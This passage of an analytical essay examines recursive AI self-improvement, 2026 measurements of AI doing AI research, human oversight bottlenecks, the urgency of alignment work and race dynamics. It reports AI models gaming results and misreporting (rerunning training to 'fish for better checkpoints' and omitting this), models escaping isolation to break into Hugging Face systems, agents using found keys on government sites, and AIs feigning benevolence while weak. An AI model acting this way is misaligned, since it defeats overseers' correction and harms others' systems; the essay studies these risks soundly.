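With k at 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and the second about fourteen, so people have more time at each successive stage. With k at 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. With k at 1.5, the first takes seven months, the second five and the third three and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Long before becoming infinitely capable, a real machine would run into some limit that the equation omits.

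In the row for six months, the fastest AI is only 14% ahead of the slowest, a difference that a rough measure of ability could easily miss. A year later, it is five times as capable as the slowest. This should worry anyone who plans to watch and react. Good's 1965 argument doesn't help to tell these cases apart, because it shows at most that k is greater than zero.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made this the central question and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He introduced it with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

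The pile's output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react. Fermi knew about the delay and had calculated beforehand roughly when the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands minds well enough to make the corresponding calculation, so an AI developer who sees smooth progress is in a worse position than Fermi was. He did not offer the pile as evidence about AI.

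Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that the feedback might be strong. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to reach. People have also benefited enormously from farming, science and computers, but they could not use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. This difference between people and AI is a better argument than the evolutionary timeline. The timeline is weak evidence about engineering, since Yudkowsky himself called his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified" and natural selection is a very different process from a research programme.

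### When good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher Thorstad objects that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Yudkowsky had described an extreme version, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. Suppose an AI's ability is the base-10 logarithm of the work that goes into it. A thousand units of work give an ability of 3. If the AI then adds its own 3 units to the thousand, its ability rises to 3.0013, and further rounds add practically nothing. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only slightly more done than one.

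But returns can diminish without stopping an explosion. Suppose the AI does all the research and the amount it does in a year is proportional to its ability, so it works twice as fast after each doubling of ability. If the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, the AI finishes it sooner, even though ideas have become harder to find (k = 1.5). If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the pace is steady (k = 1). If it takes 2.8 times as much, each doubling takes longer (k = 0.5). Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds only if difficulty rises fast enough to cancel the extra speed, and the general observation that research gets harder does not establish that.

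Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to show that difficulty does rise this fast. He started from Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance might also grow in proportion to intelligence. The increases in effort and recalcitrance would then cancel, and intelligence would grow by a constant amount each year.

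He then looked at prediction, which almost every intelligent activity needs. A machine that makes forecasts has four ways to improve:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without evidence.
- It can get better data, which means going out and collecting it.

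Benthall concluded that a machine cannot make itself much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. It would need more hardware and data, which might become steadily harder to get.

A ceiling on ability matters little if it is far above the human level. Benthall shows that calculation has a perfect limit, but not how close people or present machines are to it. The strength of his point about data depends on the subject. A machine studying what a drug does to people over twenty years has to wait for the results, however clever it is, but a machine testing whether a program runs faster can make its own data in seconds by running it. Much of AI research is closer to testing programs. Benthall did not think his argument was decisive, but he saw it as a reason to worry more about who controls data and less about intelligence explosions.

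### Computing power and experiments

The equation leaves out everything the AI needs besides its own ability. A researcher with a promising idea for training an AI still has to test it on chips that somebody had to make and pay for. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so discoveries grow with the square root of labour. If AI multiplied the labour by 100 while the supply of chips stayed fixed, discoveries would come only ten times as fast.

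Cotra's model may overstate how fast self-improvement could go, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing experiments, perhaps by choosing better ones. If some questions can be settled only by training a very large model for several months, more labour won't shorten the wait. However, a more efficient training method lets a developer do more with the same chips, so self-improvement may ease the limit on experiments.

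Chip shortages would also give people some control. An AI that needs a new factory before it can improve further depends on thousands of people who might refuse to help. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario of explosive self-improvement, the AI avoids this dependence at first by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, and it is far more capable by the time these easy gains run out.

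### One machine or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, disputed that one machine could pull far ahead of everyone else. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky attributed to him a position between fizzle and explosion, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, progress comes from many people and firms building on each other's work. Each AI is a small addition to an economy of billions of people and contributes a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. AI speeds up growth gradually as machines take over more of the work.

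The change Hanson expected was gradual only in a relative sense. He predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react, and no single machine could dictate the result.

Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide because human inventors have never been able to reinvest their gains in better brains. He argued that an AI can, so its growth should be much faster than past human growth. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but not to expect one project to get all of it. Rivals may have similar AIs, and the first project to make a discovery may not keep it to itself for long.

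On this point, Hanson's picture is closer than Yudkowsky's to the AI industry of 2026. Self-improvement now involves whole companies using thousands of chips bought from other firms, and several companies are doing it at the same time. But a company is much smaller than an economy. When one laboratory trains a better model, all its researchers can use it immediately, before anyone outside can. If that speeds up the next model, the gain stays within the laboratory for a while, though it isn't confined to a single machine.

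Correction could also be difficult in Hanson's scenario. If a dozen firms have similar AIs with similar faults, no single mistake decides everything, but somebody has to find and repair the fault at every firm while all of them are speeding up.

### What AI can do in AI research

For decades nobody could measure any of this, but by 2026 several groups had tested how much of AI research an AI can do. The results depend heavily on whether someone has already defined success.

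In a test that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents based on Claude researched whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant performing as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant performing as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

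Anthropic also tested models' judgment on 129 moments, picked from records of real work, when a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Each model saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise to 64% shows improvement, but it doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because people had done badly at those 129 moments.

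Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. The AIs had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each AI had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to testing them. For comparison, Epoch used a recent method by human researchers that the AIs had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

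OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the technique Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the small improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. Epoch has so far compared the models against only one human invention, and they might have done better or worse on another.

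Their reports were misleading, too. When they made little progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with lucky scores. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a small example of the danger in letting AIs build their successors, because people cannot correct a fault if the AI that should report it presents it as a success.

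Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be online. An agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

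The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas similar to the human researchers' but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many weaknesses that the human judges later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

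The judges knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were too poor for this to matter. Two papers are a small sample, but the failures resemble those in Epoch's test. The agents could carry out almost any step, but they were bad at noticing when an approach was failing and at starting again.

These results seem to rule out full recursive self-improvement with the models of mid-2026, but not a large speed-up, since people can supply the judgment and leave the rest to machines. Anthropic argues that the part left to machines is most of the work, because AI progress comes mainly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas come only every few years.

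### How much faster one laboratory is moving

The best evidence on the overall speed-up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusual access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

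According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

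METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. A rough calculation gives the same answer, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The estimate reworks METR's figures, so it is not a second measurement. Less than three months earlier, the group had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even in its most aggressive forecast. The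 group's members have since moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

Doubling the pace of a laboratory takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra reasons as follows:

1. Ability depends on training methods and on the computing power used for training. If the growth in computing power has not sped up, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast.
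2. Better methods require experiments as well as labour. Under her square-root assumption, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace goes on rising. This brings her to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cotra's estimate rests on rounded assumptions, so the agreement could be partly luck. A tenfold speed-up would also be surprising given the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that an expert who checks the work every few hours can prevent most of the failures that ruined a six-day project.

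These figures do not settle the value of k. If ability grows by a constant percentage each year, k is 1, and if that percentage rises because the AI has become more capable, k is above 1. A pace that doubled because of AI fits a k above 1, but it also fits a single jump in which AI took over one large part of the work, such as coding, and the pace then settled at a new level. To tell these apart, we would need to see whether the first jump causes a second. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This weakens Thorstad's objection for the near future, though a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it.

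### Whether people can keep up

Anthropic has already found that human review is one bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that has not sped up limits how fast the whole can run. Suppose human checking takes a tenth of the total time, and machines begin doing the rest 50 times as fast as before. The whole process then runs about 8.5 times as fast, and even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than ten times as fast.

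As long as people insist on checking everything, the speed of their checking limits the pace of improvement, so improvement cannot outrun correction by much. But a company has a growing reason to check less as the machines get faster. If human checking takes a tenth of the total time at first, skipping it saves little time. Once the machines are 50 times as fast, the same checking takes up about 85% of the total.

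Anthropic now has a copy of Claude read every proposed change to its code before it goes in. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, which human experts had missed. But if the reviewer and the writer of the code share a fault, the reviewer may not recognise it.

Conitzer doubts that a human signature means much in such a system. He compares the person signing to a judge who is deciding whether to grant bail and sees that a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Even experienced judges tend to defer to such programs, although they know this kind of case well. Overruling a superhuman AI that argues that its even more capable successor is safe would be harder still.

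Companies have also promised to watch for warning signs, and it is already unclear whether the first has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had also crossed the next threshold, for "dramatic" acceleration, while the company was saying it might do so imminently.

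OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three models in that family below its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Yet The Decoder reported that the largest had helped post-train the smallest from a fairly loose instruction. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page card does not mention this. Better measurement would help settle such disputes, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

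### What might come out

If self-improvement does get far ahead of its human supervisors, how much they could still do would depend on what it produces. It might stall and leave a somewhat better version of present AI. For the case where it does take off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels.

At the first level, the result is a "supercharged" version of today's AI. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections. People could prepare for this in familiar ways, such as securing computer networks and automated laboratories.

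At the second level, the AI acts in the physical world on its own. It runs factories that build robots, has the robots build more factories, and perhaps sends out space probes. People can still follow its reasoning, so they might see what was wrong with its plans, but by then they might not have the power to change them.

At the third level, people can no longer understand what the AI is doing, because it thinks about the world in concepts they don't have. Conitzer compares them to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner before going to the park, but not on the move, even if the owner sincerely wants it, and afterward the dog will have only a dim idea of what happened. An AI at this level might care about human wishes and still be unable to get a meaningful answer about its most important decisions, so asking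 people to correct it would achieve little, however slowly it improved.

Anthropic seems to expect something milder. It says that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how most people live, because drug trials, elections and friendships would still take time. Conitzer observes that this does not describe the third level, and perhaps not even the second. He doesn't know how anyone would show that one level is more likely than another, and he is not sure anyone has thought much about the question.

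## Why the work was said to be unable to wait

If people may not be able to correct a fast-improving AI, they have to get its goals right beforehand. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that this work had to start at once, although they did not know when such an AI would arrive.

### Important, urgent and imminent

A danger is important if the stakes are high, imminent if it is near, and urgent if work on it has to start now. Suppose a disastrous flood hits a town about once a century, and a flood wall takes 30 years to build. A flood this year is unlikely, so the danger is not imminent, but the wall is urgent because each year of delay leaves the town exposed for another year. If the town could build the wall in a weekend and floods could be predicted a month ahead, the danger would be just as important, but work on the wall would not have to start yet.

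The early texts argued that the work was important and urgent without predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build such an AI, so they could neither be confident that one would arrive in the next few decades nor rule it out. Researchers had underestimated the difficulty before, most famously at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, but they now had better learning algorithms, faster hardware, more money and enormous datasets. Given the stakes, the paper recommended planning for the possibility that AI would arrive in the medium term.

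MIRI wrote in 2013 that the work should start "as early as possible, since basic research often takes a lot of time", a reason that does not depend on when advanced AI will arrive. MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, from 2015, says that its researchers tended to have no strong beliefs about when machines would become smarter than people, though they thought human-level AI would probably come within a century. The four claims are about how capable and influential machines could become and why they would not be beneficial by default. They support the conclusion that AI is important, but none of them is about when the work should begin.

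To justify starting immediately, a supporter has to show that the stakes are enormous, and also that nobody gets a second attempt, that the research is slow, that careless methods become easier with time, and that rivals will not wait. A critic does not refute the case for urgency just by showing that superintelligence is at least thirty years away.

### Only one attempt

If each attempt at a new kind of bridge has a 50% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and engineers usually improve those odds by learning from the collapses. A failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive, or nobody with enough power to try again, in which case the chance of success would stay at 50%.

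In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described how he came to take the problem seriously. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have killed him and everyone else. His careful arguments for going ahead at full speed would not have prevented this. Nor would running the best project available, since an AI can be safer than all its rivals and still be fatal. He decided that his only safe course would have been to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe.

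That rule would have prevented most useful inventions, because nobody knows in advance that a new machine is safe. It makes sense only if people cannot recover from the first serious mistake. One objection is that a superintelligence will not be the first AI anyone builds, so developers can practise on weaker systems, whose failures people survive.

Yudkowsky debated this objection with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an Open Philanthropy transcript from around the start of 2014. Steinhardt doubted that a system whose decisions had worked 10,000 times would suddenly suggest something terrible. He pointed out that no single part of a brain makes all the decisions, and that if a surgeon cuts one part out, the rest keeps working.

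Yudkowsky replied that good test results are a poor guide once conditions change, an objection he had earlier illustrated with the army's tank detector. A superintelligence would operate under conditions that its developers had never been able to vary. His example was the human brain, which evolution tested in an environment without high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people in the modern environment "don't go that haywire". Yudkowsky conceded that a system built to survive many kinds of damage gains some extra robustness by accident, but he doubted that statistical testing could raise the chance of success even to 90%.

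The 2010 paper gives another reason to distrust practice. An unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one while it is weak, because people would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve its goals. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they write down their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. The same methods may fail on models that do neither.

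An accident in the summer of 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People noticed, stopped the work and strengthened the controls, so they got a second attempt. But nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and controls that OpenAI had relied on failed against more capable models. Conitzer observes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

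Practice helps, but developers seem to learn more from it about the failures they have already had than about the next ones. How much it helps depends on how different the first system that people cannot stop is from the last one that they can.

### Work that takes twenty years

Yudkowsky expected the research to be slow partly because he did not think anyone could add Friendliness to a finished AI. He told Karnofsky and the others that he had never had much hope of going to some project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and using the research to make its AI safe. The builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He could imagine reusing individual parts of a carelessly built system, but not turning the whole system into a Friendly AI.

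Steinhardt thought instead that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development someone can apply it. Companies' current practice is closer to his view, since they train a large network first and do much of the work on its behaviour afterwards. No one knows whether this will be enough for a superintelligence.

A made-up example shows how a long lead time can make work urgent. Suppose the research takes 20 years, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40, with the chance rising by two percentage points a year between those dates. The research might also get easier as better tools and more realistic systems become available, so the last row shows the case where waiting cuts the work to five years.

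| When the work starts | How long it takes | When it is ready | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 years | Year 20 | 10% |
| In 20 years | 20 years | Year 40 | 50% |
| In 20 years | 5 years | Year 25 | 20% |

Waiting is a bad idea even in the last row, where 20 years of waiting save 15 years of work, or three-quarters of the total. The answer still comes five years later than it could have, because waiting brings the finish forward only if each year of waiting shortens the work by more than a year.

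The early researchers might spend 20 years on the wrong problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this, and that if it happens, others do the work in five years once the right problem is clear. The chance of being late is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 19%, which is one percentage point lower than with waiting. If being late means that eight billion people die, that one point saves 80 million lives on average, so the high stakes can make even a very unpromising early start worthwhile. But the 20 years of research will probably produce nothing useful, and the same people could have done something else with that time.

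In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people are nearsighted about time, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later find that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

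Ord found other kinds of work more valuable early on. It's better to correct a wrong course sooner, and someone who learns a skill early has more years to use it. An hour spent persuading others to join the cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought it plausible that this kind of work was worth ten times as much if done early.

Ord discusses the premise about slow research in his essay under the name "serial depth". Builders of a skyscraper have to finish one storey before they start the next, and hiring more builders does not remove that constraint. If Friendliness requires many discoveries that each depend on the last, the work has to start early. Ord was less certain about this premise than about the others. The business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, so he could not tell how far ahead the research had to begin.

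Yudkowsky and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2010. They expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer, and they recommended work whose benefits would compound in the meantime. Their list included theoretical research on stable goals, better forecasting, models of how AI might develop, and ways for countries to avoid an arms race.

Some of MIRI's technical research also served purposes Ord would have approved of. In the conversation with Steinhardt and Amodei, Muehlhauser said this research attracted stronger thinkers and more attention from universities than strategy research did. He also expected some insights into strategy to come only from trying to solve the technical problem.

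Ord's warning about specific research has held up well. Much of MIRI's early technical work was about agents that reason by proof, and the leading systems of 2026 do not work that way. As the example above shows, this does not make the research a mistake, since a gamble with a 90% chance of failing will usually fail. But it does suggest that the people who called the work urgent understood why it should be done better than they understood what it was.

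Twelve years later, in *Broad Timelines*, Ord was more worried about waiting. He guesses that AI that transforms the world will arrive in three to a hundred years, and he does not expect the uncertainty to go away until the events are upon us. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as usual just because it probably won't. Ord recommends that governments and academics prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He still sees value in projects that take many years, such as founding a research field, since there may be time for them.

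Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the debate has shifted. Before ChatGPT, people who spoke of "short" timelines often meant 10 to 20 years, and they argued for starting immediately because preparation might take that long. MIRI's case also rested on how long preparation might take. Many people now also argue that the danger is close.

### Whether careless methods get easier

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky compared Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species" and listed four ways to do it:

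- Try many designs, keep a few that work without necessarily understanding them, and join them together until the result can improve itself.
- Build a system that changes itself by something like directed evolution, so that nothing keeps its goal fixed.
- Develop a real theory of self-improvement, but give the AI a goal that does not mean what the programmer thinks it means.
- Use brute force.

The last method gets easier every year because of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money. More computing power lets "blind probers" test more designs, which makes up for their lack of insight. But Yudkowsky added that it "helps not at all" on Friendly AI. If he is right, a disaster gets easier to cause every year, and the passing time does nothing to prevent one unless somebody is doing the research.

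The reasoning depends on there being no safe way to use trial and error to build a superintelligence that stays Friendly. People can build a better chess program by running a million versions and keeping the one that wins, but testing a million superintelligences this way would mean letting each one act on the world.

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was less sure about the first half. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, not a hardware problem that Moore's law would solve. The 2004 view was closer to what happened. Developers did need new ideas, but they made much of their progress by training larger networks on more data and keeping what worked, often without being able to explain why it worked.

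The second half was too strong, because computing power has also produced models that can help with safety research, such as the agents that reduced all ten of the faults they worked on at Anthropic. More computing power also lets a developer supervise its models more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

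It is unclear whether this kind of help extends to a superintelligence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues could measure each fault, but they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They tested for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so their methods may have damaged other abilities.

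Bowkis and colleagues examine the more ambitious plan, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Human researchers and one generation of agents estimate the probability that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the developers put the next generation to work, which includes helping to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents sabotage nothing, the plan could end with people confidently switching on a misaligned AI.

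The argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. People are often systematically wrong about whether someone has done a fuzzy task well. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more powerful AI is a fuzzy task. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, as when Michelson and Morley's measurements helped persuade physicists to abandon the ether. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors, because they might discover them only by releasing the AI.

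Errors by AI agents may also be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train the agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones that judges tend to miss. An agent might also make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as naming the file for a test of secret scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

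Even many correct studies can mislead. Suppose ten studies test for hidden goals, and each has a 30% chance of missing them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none of the studies will find anything if it is. The chance that all ten miss them is then more than 10%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such a theory.

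Conitzer has a simpler reason to doubt the plan to have AI do the alignment research. People would still have to build that AI, and building it would be the last alignment work they did. If they do not understand the dangers well enough to do the rest of the work, he doubts that they will do this part well. He thinks some automated help would be better than none, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

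None of this shows that automated research will fail. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains the same kinds of error, and they propose experiments that could show how often AI agents make them. A weaker version of the 2004 claim still holds. More computing power helps research on both an AI's abilities and its goals, but it probably helps research on abilities more. Computing power helps most where people can measure success, and they can measure an AI's abilities more easily than its goals.

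### Rivals who will not wait

Even a developer who accepts all of this may be afraid of losing a race. Shane Legg raised this problem with Yudkowsky in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved Friendliness before building an AI was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a destination sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. That is true for the careful project, but it doesn't slow down the others.

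In MIRI's view in 2013, the work was urgent because a Friendly AI project had to finish before careless ones. To do that, it needed some advantage over its competitors, since careless projects would otherwise have a lead too large for "casual altruism" to overcome. MIRI thought that bringing together the smartest researchers might matter more than giant supercomputers.

Conitzer uses game theory to examine competitors' incentives. In his model, two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each start also causes expected damage of r to each player. The table gives the results for r = 3/4, with player A's payoff first in each pair.

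| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A holds off | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 and loses 3/4 by starting, so A is better off by 1/4. B reasons in the same way. They both start and end up with −1/2 each, although they could have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. It occurs whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both players benefit from starting. If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start, because the loss from starting exceeds the gain.

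In this version, two starts do twice as much damage as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no damage. With r = 3/2, the payoffs are:

| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds off | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now A should hold off if B holds off, but should start if B starts, because the damage will happen anyway and A may as well have the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if one will light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. Conitzer suspects people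 could drift into this position because they have always lit small candles and then carry on when only large ones are for sale.

The two games call for different remedies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would break a promise to hold off, so somebody has to enforce it. In the Stag Hunt, each player wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Let q be the probability A assigns to B holding off. Starting gives A a payoff of 1 − r whatever B does, while holding off gives −r(1 − q) on average, so holding off is better if q is greater than 1/r. If r is 3/2, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold off. If r is 10, anything above 10% is enough.

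Players therefore need very little trust to stop, provided they agree that the danger is extreme. If B thinks that r is only 1/4, B will start no matter what A does, and A's best reply in the second game is to start as well. The model also leaves out a lot, including third players and the possibility that one side suffers more than the other. Some people at the October event told Conitzer that the race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and he expects the truth to lie between his two extremes. He adds that real development has no single button, but that people could create something like one by agreeing on a clear red line.

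### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI has stopped work on its most capable models at least twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its leading models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security measures had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

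Anthropic did not follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Both companies signed a letter on "pacing" the development of frontier AI, but neither was stopping it.

The second pause came in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and used them, although they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume when confident in additional safeguards and expected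 to pause again. It resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while even when its main rival does not. They are weaker evidence that companies can escape a Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer whose models break into other companies' computers suffers much of the damage itself, so it has selfish reasons to stop, as in the first game with r above 1. OpenAI also stopped to continue more safely, which is different from deciding not to build something.

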